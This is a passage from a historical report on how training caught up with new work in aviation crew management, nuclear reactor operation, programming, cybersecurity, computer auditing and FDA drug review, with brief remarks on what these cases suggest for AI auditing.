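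Crew resource management teaches a crew to share information, divide up the work and challenge each other's mistakes. It grew partly out of the crash, but NASA was already studying human error in airline accidents, and the Dutch airline KLM used the British researcher Elwin Edwards's ideas in a course in the late 1970s. In 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines and government officials, where its researchers traced most crashes blamed on human error to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The workshop was especially relevant to United because the crashed plane was its own. According to NASA's *Airline Crew Training*, United started its programme as a result of the workshop, and many other airlines adopted it or wrote their own.

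United Airlines' crew resource management course, which began in 1981, was the first comprehensive one in the United States. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how consultants adapted it from a seminar for corporate managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management styles, and many airlines' courses of the period used games unrelated to flying, such as ranking supplies for a party stranded on the Moon. Some pilots dismissed the training as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities. Their criticism of the content had some merit, because the early courses taught general leadership without defining what a good crew member should do in a cockpit.

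Later courses were closer to the job, covering how to brief a crew, make decisions under stress and interrupt a chain of errors. Many airlines also had crews practise a whole flight in a simulator, from departure to arrival. The instructor introduced an emergency that no one could manage alone, and a camera recorded the crew. The pilots then watched the recording, which could show a captain that he hadn't listened to his crew when he was sure he had.

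In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began letting airlines design their own pilot training if they joined its voluntary Advanced Qualification Program, taught crew resource management to all flight crews and tested it in the simulator. Most major airlines were moving to the programme by the late 1990s. The FAA issued a binding rule in December 1995. From 19 March 1998 an airline could not use a pilot who had not completed approved crew training, and the same condition applied to flight attendants and dispatchers a year later.

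### What crew training changed

Nobody could show that the training prevented accidents. Crashes are so rare, and the courses varied so much, that Helmreich and colleagues thought the accident rate would never settle the question. If an airline averaged one crash every four years before the training, its chance of having no crashes in the next four years would be 37 per cent if the training did nothing and 61 per cent if it halved the risk. Four years without a crash would therefore be weak evidence either way. Reports of minor incidents don't solve the problem, because pilots choose whether to file them.

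Researchers studied behaviour and attitudes instead. Observers on ordinary flights, where crews faced no penalty for what they did, found that crews worked together better when their training included full simulator flights and regular refresher courses. Pilots' attitudes also improved after training. This evidence is useful because the surveys covered attitudes that had played a part in real accidents, but it does not show that training reduced crashes. Helmreich and his colleagues had also helped develop the field and had FAA funding, so they were not disinterested judges.

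The researchers' less flattering results are therefore more persuasive. A few pilots at every airline rejected the ideas, and remedial courses did little for them. When the researchers surveyed pilots again several years after their first course, support for the basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had taken refresher courses. The researchers could only suggest that managers and check pilots might not have backed the training, and that courses extended to flight attendants and other staff might have become too general. Many pilots had also lost sight of the training's purpose. When asked what it was for, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better", with no mention of catching errors.

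Some pilots also ignored specific lessons about automation. Several airlines taught crews to check and acknowledge each other's changes to the flight computer, and to fly by hand in busy airspace rather than stop to reprogram it. Observers found that a significant percentage of pilots didn't follow this advice on ordinary flights. These pilots had taken the course and could presumably have passed a test on it, so coverage figures would have counted them as trained.

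Courses also transferred badly between countries. A junior pilot taught that it is disrespectful to contradict a superior won't necessarily start doing it because an American instructor recommends it. Helmreich and colleagues proposed presenting the training everywhere as a way to manage error. Crews would try to avoid mistakes, catch the ones they made, and limit the damage from those they missed. Helmreich's group had not yet tested whether this worked better.

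### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 a pump failure shut down the reactor at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, and another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the reactor. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died at the plant.

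The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded in October 1979 that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse. It did not blame only the operators, but also criticised their training, unclear procedures and the failure of companies and regulators to learn from earlier events. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had cut back the cooling water, as also happened at Three Mile Island. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had urged it to send operators clear instructions, but these never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

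Reactor operators, unlike Army pilots in 1930, already needed a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the examination, and candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average, and there was no minimum level of education. Operators can use a simulator to practise only the emergencies its designers have imagined, and the one these operators had used could not reproduce what they saw on the night of the accident, when the pressure fell while the water level appeared to rise.

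### The industry's institute and the federal rules

The power companies responded within nine months, setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect plants and set standards for running them. Every company with an operating nuclear plant joined. The owners knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care about the others' training.

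The Kemeny Commission had wanted the NRC to accredit the schools that trained operators, but the industry took on the job itself. INPO began accrediting individual plants' training programmes in the early 1980s, and in 1985 it created the National Academy for Nuclear Training, whose independent board decided whether each programme met the standard. The academy is a system for approving training at the plants, not a single campus, and it covers maintenance workers, technicians and engineers as well as control-room operators.

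The NRC's own changes came in stages:

- **1980:** The NRC raised the pass mark in the operators' written examination and set a minimum for each section, so strength in one subject could no longer hide ignorance of another. It also told plants to train staff to limit damage to a reactor core.
- **1987:** A new licensing rule made a simulator part of the operating test. Plants had until May 1991 to have a suitable one. The rule covered everybody with a licence to operate a reactor, including those who had qualified years earlier, because they had to requalify regularly.
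- **1993:** A separate rule required systematic training for nine groups of plant staff, from shift supervisors to chemistry technicians. Each company had to base the training on an analysis of the job and check that it worked.

In a 1982 law, Congress told the NRC to deal with training. The NRC issued a policy statement in 1985 that relied on the industry's accreditation, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had demanded binding requirements. The resulting 1993 rule mostly turned what plants were already doing into a legal duty.

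But voluntary reform had weaknesses. In one assessment, the NRC described a training measure introduced after the accident as semi-voluntary, because each company judged whether its own training was adequate. INPO and the NRC studied routine tasks that operators at many plants had in common. They left each company to work out what its staff needed to know about their own plant when something went wrong, which was where training had failed at Three Mile Island.

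In *Three Mile Island*, NRC historian J. Samuel Walker calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation (Walker, 2004). The NRC's ten-year review in 1989 reported substantial changes. But plants also rewrote their emergency instructions and improved control rooms during those years, so it is hard to tell how much of any safety improvement came from training.

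### The five dates

The Army's training lag for instrument flying was about fifteen years, from the late 1920s to the compulsory annual course of 1943. McIntosh's figure of thirty years is longer because it runs from the first experiments to a mature system.

| Date | Instrument flying in the US Army | Crew resource management | Reactor accident training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | About 1928: airlines start to fly routinely in cloud | 1978: Portland crash (a substitute date) | 1957: first full-scale US nuclear power plant |
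| First organised course | 1930: course for advanced students | 1981: United Airlines | 1980: training to limit core damage |
| Common standard | 1943: one method and new manuals | 1990: the FAA's voluntary programme | 1985: the industry's academy |
| Requirement | 1943: annual course and tests for all pilots | 1998: pilots can't fly for an airline without it | 1987: simulator in the licence test |
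| Coverage | 1948 at the latest | 1998 at the latest | About 1991, when simulators were due |
| Training lag | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| From disaster to requirement | 9 years | 20 years | 8 years |

Some of these dates depend on judgement. The Army had required practice and flight tests in 1935, which would cut its lag to seven years, but those rules did not ensure that pilots were taught anything, and the Army soon stopped enforcing them properly. The airlines' lag for instrument flying was only about four years. No new machine gives a starting date for crew resource management. Pilots had shared cockpits for decades, so counting from the crash understates its lag. For reactors, 1987 is the date for licensed operators, and 1993 is the date for other plant staff.

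Training covered crews and reactor operators soon after it was required because the rules applied to people already at work. In medicine, the 1912 rules applied only to new doctors, and the gap between requirement and coverage was about two decades. An employer that must keep its staff qualified can close most of that gap within a few years.

### How much the disasters did

More deaths did not mean faster reform. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the plant, yet the industry set up an institute in nine months and the NRC made its licence test stricter within a year. The Portland crash killed ten people, but the federal training requirement took twenty years. Nuclear reform was faster largely because the NRC already licensed each operator and could change the examination, while the FAA preferred to let airlines experiment first. No regulator has comparable licensing power over staff at the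 companies involved in the AI incidents of 2026.

Disasters also drew attention to reformers who were already at work. Ocker had his spinning chair eight years before the air mail deaths, and Link had a working trainer that few people would buy. The Army could not have doubled its instrument training within three months of the first crash without existing courses, equipment and people who knew how to use them. The 1979 workshop likewise drew on research NASA had already done.

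The attention faded, though. The Army was enforcing its instrument rules less strictly within five years of 1934, and airline pilots became less enthusiastic about crew training even though they kept attending refresher courses. The Army finally kept its standards up because its bombers over Europe had to fly through cloud on about half their missions.

Training can be reformed without a disaster. The airlines taught instrument flying in the early 1930s largely because cancelled flights cost money. Disasters also seem to prompt reform more often than they do, because accidents that changed nothing get less attention. The valve at Davis-Besse stuck open eighteen months before the one at Three Mile Island, and operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Few people outside the industry heard about it, and the training stayed as it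 was.

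## Programmers and security specialists, 1955–2025

Pilots and reactor operators had employers, licences or examiners when their training had to change, but computer programming in 1955 had almost none of these. About 1,200 Americans wrote programs then, and no American university had a computer science department. One employer later trained hundreds of programmers in about two years, while universities had no standard degree until 1968. Computer security began to organise as an occupation in the late 1980s, and its members still disagree about how many specialists the world needs.

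### Programmers for SAGE

SAGE was the US Air Force's computer system for air defence. It took in radar data, tracked aircraft and helped controllers direct fighters towards them. Its programs had to process data as it arrived, and few programmers had written anything like that. A division of the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, took on the programming. In 1956 the division became a separate non-profit company, the System Development Corporation (SDC).

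Baum's *The System Builders* (1981) describes how SDC found its programmers. Baum had worked at SDC since 1958 and the company published his book, so his claims about its importance need some caution, but he had access to its archives. In February 1956 SDC hired Harold Willson to run recruitment and told him he might need 200 people. Over the next five years, his staff hired about 7,000 people for all kinds of jobs.

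Applicants took two psychological tests, one of mental abilities and one of temperament, which SDC's researchers had found predicted success in programming reasonably well. Interviewers described the job to those who passed and asked, as one recruiter put it, "whether they knew what it was". The most promising received an offer on the spot or by telex. Trainees with no experience earned $350 a month, about the same as in most other entry-level jobs.

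When SDC later studied its trainees, it found that men and women performed equally well and that people without degrees did as well as graduates. Mathematics and physical science students got slightly higher marks. A rule like Flexner's requirement of two years of college would have shut out capable people, though the results don't show that anybody could learn to program, because the trainees had all passed SDC's selection.

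The first trainees took an eight-week IBM course on the SAGE computer, the Q-7. In January 1957 SDC added eight weeks on the SAGE programs. Each day students had six hours of lectures, two hours of study with instructors, and homework. They were running simple programs by the end of the second week. 700 employees trained this way in Massachusetts and New York between 1955 and 1957.

A new field normally lacks teachers, but SDC could draw on IBM, which taught trainees about the computer, and on its own staff. SDC's other main business was training radar crews with simulated air attacks, so it already employed hundreds of training specialists, many of them psychologists.

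Half of the trainees had left within four years of starting and 70 per cent within seven, a loss of about 16 per cent a year. SDC had to follow Air Force pay guidelines, and after two years an ambitious programmer could double his salary at a company such as Northrop or Litton. The work had also become duller by 1958, when much of it consisted of correcting and installing programs that others had designed. SDC did not try to stop other companies recruiting its staff. Its president, Melvin Kappler, thought that a non-profit company should act as "a university for programmers". By 1963 SDC had 4,300 employees, and about 6,000 others had left.

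SDC veterans liked to say that they had trained the country's first 3,000 programmers. The claim is hard to check, and the 6,000 people who left SDC included psychologists and secretaries as well as programmers. Baum also compares the more than 10,000 student weeks of programming instruction at SDC in 1957 with the 2,500 that all the computer manufacturers together provided in 1954, but the manufacturers had presumably expanded their courses by 1957. Still, no other employer seems to have trained programmers on this scale, and the Air Force paid for the training.

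### A degree in computer science

Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962, and Stanford followed in 1965. *Computer Science Curriculum Developments in the 1960s* (Gupta, 2007) describes conferences that debated what the subject included and whether universities should offer degrees in it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) set up a curriculum committee in the mid-1960s under William Atchison of the University of Maryland. It published preliminary recommendations in September 1965 and the final report, Curriculum 68, in March 1968. The report described 22 courses, with prerequisites, detailed outlines and reading lists, so a department could start teaching from it almost directly. It made recommendations for bachelor's and master's degrees but not for doctorates.

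ACM later said that its Curriculum 68 had formed the basis of computer science degrees for ten years. The curriculum was heavily mathematical, partly because many departments had grown out of mathematics or engineering. It was much less useful to students who wanted to write business software, which many employers needed.

SDC could turn a beginner into a working programmer in sixteen weeks, but thirteen years passed between the first SAGE course and ACM's model degree. SDC chose the students, wrote much of the syllabus, owned the jobs and could see whether a trainee's program ran. ACM's committee had to decide which knowledge would still matter on computers not yet built, then persuade departments it didn't control. But the committee's work explains only a few of the thirteen years, because most of them passed before anybody began drafting a standard.

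The two kinds of training also produced programmers with different knowledge and experience. A SAGE programmer knew one machine and often one small part of one system, and SDC had to keep changing its courses as new languages and computers appeared. A graduate with a Curriculum 68 degree knew more theory but had probably never worked on a program that needed hundreds of people.

In October 1968 NATO's science committee brought about fifty academics, manufacturers and computer users to Garmisch, in West Germany, to discuss why big software projects came in late, over budget and full of faults. The organisers chose the title "software engineering" to be provocative, because it suggested that software makers lacked the theory and working discipline of other engineers. The conference popularised the name and the complaint but produced no syllabus. The Rochester Institute of Technology started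 the first American bachelor's degree in software engineering in 1996, 28 years later.

### The licence few people wanted

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. ACM opposed the idea the following year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. Supporters could point to cases such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults contributed to massive overdoses for six patients between 1985 and 1987, at least three of whom died. But it isn't clear that licensing would have saved them, since the manufacturer had also removed hardware safety devices found on earlier models and tested the software poorly.

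Engineers need to pass an examination to get a licence, and state boards use those written by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). Its directors approved a software engineering examination in August 2009, after ten licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. They first needed a study of what software engineers do at work, and expected the whole process to take up to three years. Candidates first sat the exam in 2013.

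Only 81 people took the software engineering PE exam in five sittings. NCEES has to review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting of this one. NCEES withdrew it after the April 2019 sitting. The exam drew few candidates despite the support of professional societies. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists two organisations of the IEEE, the electrical and electronics engineers' institute, among the bodies that developed it.

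IEEE-USA InSight attributes part of the failure to a requirement that candidates first pass a general examination in engineering fundamentals, which covered material many good software engineers had never studied. That would have deterred some people, but a bigger obstacle was that they had little reason to try. Most engineers employed by American companies don't need a licence, and few employers asked software engineers for one. Reactor operators can't work without passing their examination, whereas a software engineer could fail the licensing examination, or never take it, and keep the same job at the same pay.

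### After the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It used flaws in common Unix software and guessed weak passwords. Because it kept reinfecting the same machines, many slowed to a halt. The usual estimate, a rough guess made at the time, is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

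Armed forces and banks already employed computer security specialists, and auditors who checked companies' computer controls had their own certificate. But system administrators at different universities had to work out for themselves how the worm behaved and pass on fixes by telephone, or over the network the worm was clogging. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency paid for a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University.

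In 1989 several professional societies formed a consortium, now ISC2, to certify security specialists. After agreeing on what specialists should know, it issued the first CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) certificates in 1994. Candidates today must pass an exam and usually show five years of paid work in the field. The experience rule makes the certificate more credible to employers, but it also means newcomers can't use the CISSP to enter the occupation.

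Agreement on the CISSP took five years, well under half the time computer science needed for its model degree. This was probably because the consortium only had to persuade practitioners, and no university had to change its courses. The certificate had no legal force at first. It gained some in December 2005, when the US Defense Department began to require approved commercial certificates from its security staff and contractors. Once again, the military could impose this requirement because it was the employer.

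### Degrees, scholarships and a shared vocabulary

The National Security Agency named its first seven centres of academic excellence in 1999, recognising universities with approved security courses. The status showed students and employers which courses met the government's standard, but colleges did not have to apply for it.

The government also paid students directly. A presidential directive of May 1998 led to a scholarship programme, CyberCorps, which took its first 31 students in autumn 2001. It covers up to three years of study, and graduates must then work for the same length of time in a government security job or another approved post. If they don't start within 18 months, the scholarship normally becomes a loan. The US National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) counts 5,341 graduates by October 2025, and 72 per cent of supervisors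 considered them better than other employees in similar jobs. But the programme averaged only about 220 graduates a year, and its total over 24 years equals fewer than one in 200 of the people now working in American cybersecurity.

Employers and colleges also lacked common names for the work. The National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE), a US government programme started in 2010, drew up a framework that lists the tasks, knowledge and skills for each kind of security job. The US standards institute, NIST, formally published it in 2017. Colleges can use the framework to plan courses and employers to write job advertisements, but it doesn't include a test for workers.

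Degrees came last. ACM and other societies published model guidelines for cybersecurity degrees in December 2017, and ABET accredited its first cybersecurity programmes in 2018, thirty years after the Morris worm.

### The five dates

Neither occupation has a general training requirement, so the training lag has no end date for programmers and only a partial one for security specialists.

| Date | Programmers | Security specialists |
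|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1955: about 1,200 in the United States | 1988: Morris worm (a substitute date) |
| First organised course | 1955: SAGE | 1999 at the latest: first university centres |
| Common standard | 1968: Curriculum 68 | 1994: first CISSP certificates |
| Requirement | None | 2005, for US Defense Department work only |
| Coverage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training lag | No end date | 17 years in the Defense Department, no end date elsewhere |

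The arrival dates are the weakest. Companies were using computers before 1955, and manufacturers already taught short programming courses. Security work existed before the worm, which made it a concern for ordinary administrators. Nobody can date coverage either, because without a requirement there is no list of who has been trained and no agreement on which training would count.

Software employers generally test applicants themselves, and bad code often fails quickly enough for somebody to notice. Bad security is much harder to notice, since a badly protected company may not have been attacked yet. The case for a requirement is therefore stronger in security.

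### Estimating the shortage

ISC2 used to publish the most widely quoted estimate of how many security specialists the world lacked. It asked practitioners how many people their organisations needed and subtracted the number already working. ITPro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million* reported the 2018 figure, which was based on almost 1,500 responses worldwide.

The 2024 estimate shows the weakness of the method. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports that ISC2 put the workforce at 5.5 million, up only 0.1 per cent in a year. But ISC2's estimate of the number needed rose from 9.5 million to 10.2 million, so the gap grew by 19 per cent. Almost all of that growth came from a change in what respondents thought they needed. Meanwhile, ASIS International also reported that LinkedIn had found new job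 postings falling in many countries, including the United States.

Security managers can say they need more staff without having the money to hire them, so a reported need may not correspond to a vacancy. In ISC2's 2025 survey, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, 33 per cent of the 16,029 respondents said their organisations lacked the budget for adequate staffing, 39 per cent reported hiring freezes and 24 per cent reported layoffs in security. A company can report a shortage of security staff while laying them off. Any estimate of missing AI auditors based on asking companies how many they need would have the same problem.

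In 2025, for the first time, ISC2 gave no estimate of the workforce gap, as MeriTalk noted. It explained that respondents were now more concerned about a lack of skills than a lack of staff. Fifty-nine per cent reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 per cent a year earlier, and AI was the skill they most often lacked. The change of emphasis is plausible, but ISC2 sells certificates and benefits from either kind of shortage.

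Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, lists published estimates of the global shortage of 2.8, 3.5, 4 and 4.8 million and concludes that nobody knows the exact number, though he accepts that there are many openings. Helen Patton, a former security chief, told SANS, a security training company, that she didn't think there was a shortage of talent at all. A SANS survey of nearly 3,400 managers found that employers wanted particular skills more than extra staff.

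CyberSeek, which covers the United States, is based on job advertisements instead of opinions. NICE runs it with Lightcast, a labour market data company, and CompTIA, which sells computing certificates. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* defines its main measure as the number of available workers divided by the number employers demand. In 2023 WRAL TechWire wrongly described a ratio of 69 per cent as 69 workers for every 100 job openings. Employers had posted 663,434 openings, but 1.1 million people already had security jobs, so the demand figure must include filled jobs. If demand is the 1.1 million plus the estimated gap of 466,225, the ratio is about 70 per cent.

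| Year of release | US job postings in 12 months | Supply as a share of demand | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 663,434 | 69% | 466,225 |
| 2024 | About 470,000 | 85% | 225,200 |
| 2025 | 514,359 | 74% | About 420,000 (implied) |

The figures for 2024 come from CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024), and those for 2025 from CyberSeek (2025). The last gap is a calculation that assumes a workforce of 1.2 million, as in 2024. On these numbers the shortage halved in one year and nearly doubled in the next, though the number of workers changed little. Training can't have caused swings that large. Changes in job advertising probably caused much of them. CyberSeek also expanded its data in 2025, which may account for some of the rise.

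US job advertisements have since fallen. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026), using figures from the staffing firm CyberSN, reports that US employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September 2026, the lowest total for those months in four years of records. The total was 26 per cent below that of an unusually strong 2025, but only about 4 per cent below that of 2024. Demand also moved from hands-on defence towards compliance work. Postings for penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half, while postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, to about 2,400. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, from Help Net Security, reports that demand across the G7 countries grew by 9.5 per cent in the six months to March 2026. The two counts cover different countries and only partly the same months, but they don't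 suggest a single worldwide shortage.

An estimated shortage of security workers did not guarantee jobs for CyberCorps students in 2025. Federal agencies froze hiring and withdrew job offers, some as early as February, and the programme's organisers cancelled its in-person careers fair. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) quotes a student who already owed over $100,000 and would owe another $150,000 if the scholarship turned into a loan. About 250 scholars organised to seek relief. Officials told CyberScoop that they planned a mass extension of the deadline for finding a job.

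NSF still reported a placement rate of 95.3 per cent in October 2025, but that figure covers every graduate since the programme began, so one bad year barely changes it. The programme paused new enrolments that autumn and resumed them in January 2026. It has since added AI to its name and its courses. In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards to 14 universities under the new name.

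## Computer auditors, drug reviewers and device certifiers, 1969–2024

Software engineers could ignore their licence because no law required employers to ask for it. Inspectors are in a stronger position because the law often requires companies to submit to inspection. But a law can't produce competent inspectors by the day it takes effect. Financial auditors took decades to learn how to examine computers. US drug reviewers had more applications in 1992 than they could handle, and Europe's medical device certifiers had to apply much stricter rules to thousands of products already on sale.

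### Auditing around the computer

An auditor gives an outside opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. With paper ledgers, the auditor could follow a sale from the invoice to the final total. By the mid-1960s many companies kept their books on computers, and auditors who didn't understand the machines worked around them. They took a sample of the input documents, calculated the expected results by hand, and compared them with the printout.

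This method, auditing around the computer, works for a simple payroll. But the sample may miss records that a program creates with no paper original, or a few accounts that the program treats differently from the rest. Auditors can instead audit through the computer, for example by feeding in invented transactions or checking who can alter a program.

A few people who checked computer systems for their employers began meeting informally in Los Angeles in 1967. Seven of them signed the papers for the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association in October 1969, according to the association, now called ISACA. It almost failed in 1971, when most of the board resigned because of other commitments, and it stalled until new officers revived it the next year. It held its first conference in 1973 and in 1975 published Control Objectives, a guide to good practice in controlling and auditing computer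 systems.

Equity Funding, a Los Angeles company that sold life insurance, collapsed in 1973. Its managers had been using the company's computers to help book fake insurance policies, a fraud they began in 1964 to inflate profits and the share price. After a whistleblower exposed them, the audit firm Touche Ross needed two years to confirm that the policies were fake.

Computer auditors have cited the case ever since as proof that they were needed, but it is weaker proof than it looks because the main failure had little to do with computers. A committee of the American accountants' institute concluded in 1975 that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, should have caught the fraud. The company's auditors could have written to a sample of the supposed policyholders, for example. Knowing how to search the company's files would also have helped.

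The scandal did not change practice quickly either. Internal auditors, who check their own employer's controls, still tended to see their job as covering paper records, according to EDP Analyzer (1977), a newsletter for computing managers. Senior managers left control of the systems to the computing department, which cared more about getting programs to run, and few of the people who understood the machines were checking them.

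Some employers and colleges tried to fill the gap. Fred Thomas developed Britain's first computer audit course at Kingston, and British Gas wrote its own audit guidelines in the late 1970s, according to BCS's *60 years of computing and the development of IRMA*. According to ISACA, the American association already sold books and tapes, but its members also wanted a way to show employers they were competent. They created the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) certificate, and candidates first sat its examination in 1981.

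Financial auditors could still manage without these specialists, because professional standards let them test a client's figures directly instead of relying on its computer controls. Computer auditing therefore grew as a specialism inside large audit firms, banks and government offices. Its members were so scattered that a headcount for those years is hard to give.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In their review of auditing in other industries, Brundage and colleagues identify two problems at Andersen, which was checking work it had helped to design and rewarding its staff for keeping the client happy.

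Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the audit firms of listed companies, sets their standards and inspects their work. The Act also barred firms from designing financial computer systems for companies they were auditing.

Section 404 was the part of the Act that mattered most to computer auditors. Each year, managers had to report whether the company's controls over its financial reporting worked, and the outside auditor had to give an opinion on those controls. By 2002 many of these controls were in software. If a system rejects any payment above $10,000 that lacks a second manager's approval, for example, the auditor has to establish that this rule operated properly. That means finding out who could change the program, whether anybody did, and who tested the change, and a printout doesn't contain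 that information.

Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending after mid-November 2004, so audit firms had a little over two years to prepare. The Act required work that only trained people could do and left the firms to find them. It did not mention the CISA or require anyone to hold a certificate. The deadline was feasible because computer auditing already had a professional association, a published guide and an examination that was more than twenty years old. Companies paid for the extra work through higher audit fees.

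Auditing's older weaknesses remained under the new law. Audit firms still depended on their clients for income, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for carelessness and for following checklists while missing larger problems. Wirecard, a German payments company outside the American rules, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The basic safeguard was to ask the banks that supposedly held the money to confirm it directly, much as Equity Funding's auditors could have written to policyholders.

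Brundage and colleagues favour audits of AI companies, which lends some credibility to their conclusion that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", but much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Technical training can help auditors test a system, but it doesn't make them more willing to doubt a client who pays them.

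### Drug reviewers and company fees

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where doctors, chemists, pharmacologists, statisticians and other specialists decide whether the drug is safe and effective enough to approve. By 1992, the reviewers had more work than they could finish on time, although no new machine had transformed that work. The case is therefore useful mainly as a test of how far money can fix a shortage of inspectors.

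For decades, officials had considered charging companies for drug reviews. By the FDA's account, the industry fiercely opposed every earlier proposal, and the agency doubted that fees were wise or practical. Both accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because it tied the fees to faster decisions. The FDA could spend them only on drug review and had to aim for agreed deadlines, including one for clearing its backlog of overdue applications. It also had to keep its own spending on reviews at the 1992 level, adjusted for inflation, so that Congress could not use the fees to replace public money.

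The results in the table come from GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office. Staff figures are in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on drug and biologic review | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Staff on all other FDA work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |
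| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

Approval times for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, had already fallen to five months by 1995. GAO had expected the full effects to take several years because the FDA needed time to hire and train people, so the new deadlines and a one-off effort to reduce the backlog probably explain part of the early improvement.

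Fees improved drug review, which gained 1,069 staff, but the rest of the FDA lost 1,165. Congress had not provided enough money for annual pay rises, and the FDA could not cut its spending on drug review without losing the right to collect the fees, so it cut other work. It inspected fewer medical device makers and stopped routine inspections of those with lower-risk products.

Keeping reviewers was harder than hiring them. Between 1998 and 2000 the FDA lost 14.1 per cent of its mathematical statisticians a year, compared with 3.7 per cent at the National Institutes of Health, another federal agency. At the FDA's rate, half of any group of recruits would leave in under five years. The FDA also lost 10.5 per cent of its doctors a year, more than twice the rate at the Institutes. Drug companies, whose fees paid for FDA reviewers, were hiring some of them away. Officials said the companies paid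 experienced reviewers more, and the agency responded with extra pay of up to 10 per cent for about 250 people.

The deadlines also reduced training. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend about 10 per cent of their time, or 20 days a year, on professional development. In 2000 and 2001 reviewers in the drug centre averaged 19 days, but those in the centre for biologics (products such as vaccines and gene therapies) averaged only 12. Officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines. The share of companies that said reviewers' lack of expertise was slowing approvals rose from 17 per cent in 1995 to 27 per cent in a later survey.

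A change in the goals in 1997 added to reviewers' work by setting deadlines for meetings with companies. A typical meeting during clinical trials involved 17 reviewers, and reviewers estimated that a full meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. The FDA's main deadline was for a decision, not an approval, so a reviewer who ran out of time could meet it by sending the company a letter listing the remaining problems, which started another round of review. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2001. For standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from 13 to 20 months.

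### Did the fees make drugs less safe?

Critics argued that reviewers under pressure to meet deadlines would approve dangerous drugs. GAO tested this by counting drugs with new active ingredients that later left the market for safety reasons. Six of the 193 approved in the eight years before the fees did so (3.1 per cent), compared with nine of the 259 approved in the next eight years (3.5 per cent). At the earlier rate, eight of the 259 would have left the market, one fewer than the actual number.

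The withdrawal rate rose more sharply when GAO compared shorter periods, from 1.6 per cent of drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.3 per cent of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to support a trend, and it was right, since the rate had been 4.4 per cent for 1985–88, before any fees. GAO stood by both comparisons.

Withdrawals are also a poor measure of safety. Some drugs left the market because doctors prescribed them wrongly or because a safer alternative had arrived. By the late 1990s Americans were often the first to take a new drug, so rare side effects were more likely to appear in the United States first. GAO's count also missed later withdrawals, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only a year or two. It does not include Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of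 heart attacks.

Reviewers' own accounts would be better evidence about pressure. According to *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002), the consumer group Public Citizen surveyed FDA doctors in 1998 and found that they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. The number is worrying, but there is no comparable survey from before 1992, and a supervisor can overrule a reviewer for good reasons.

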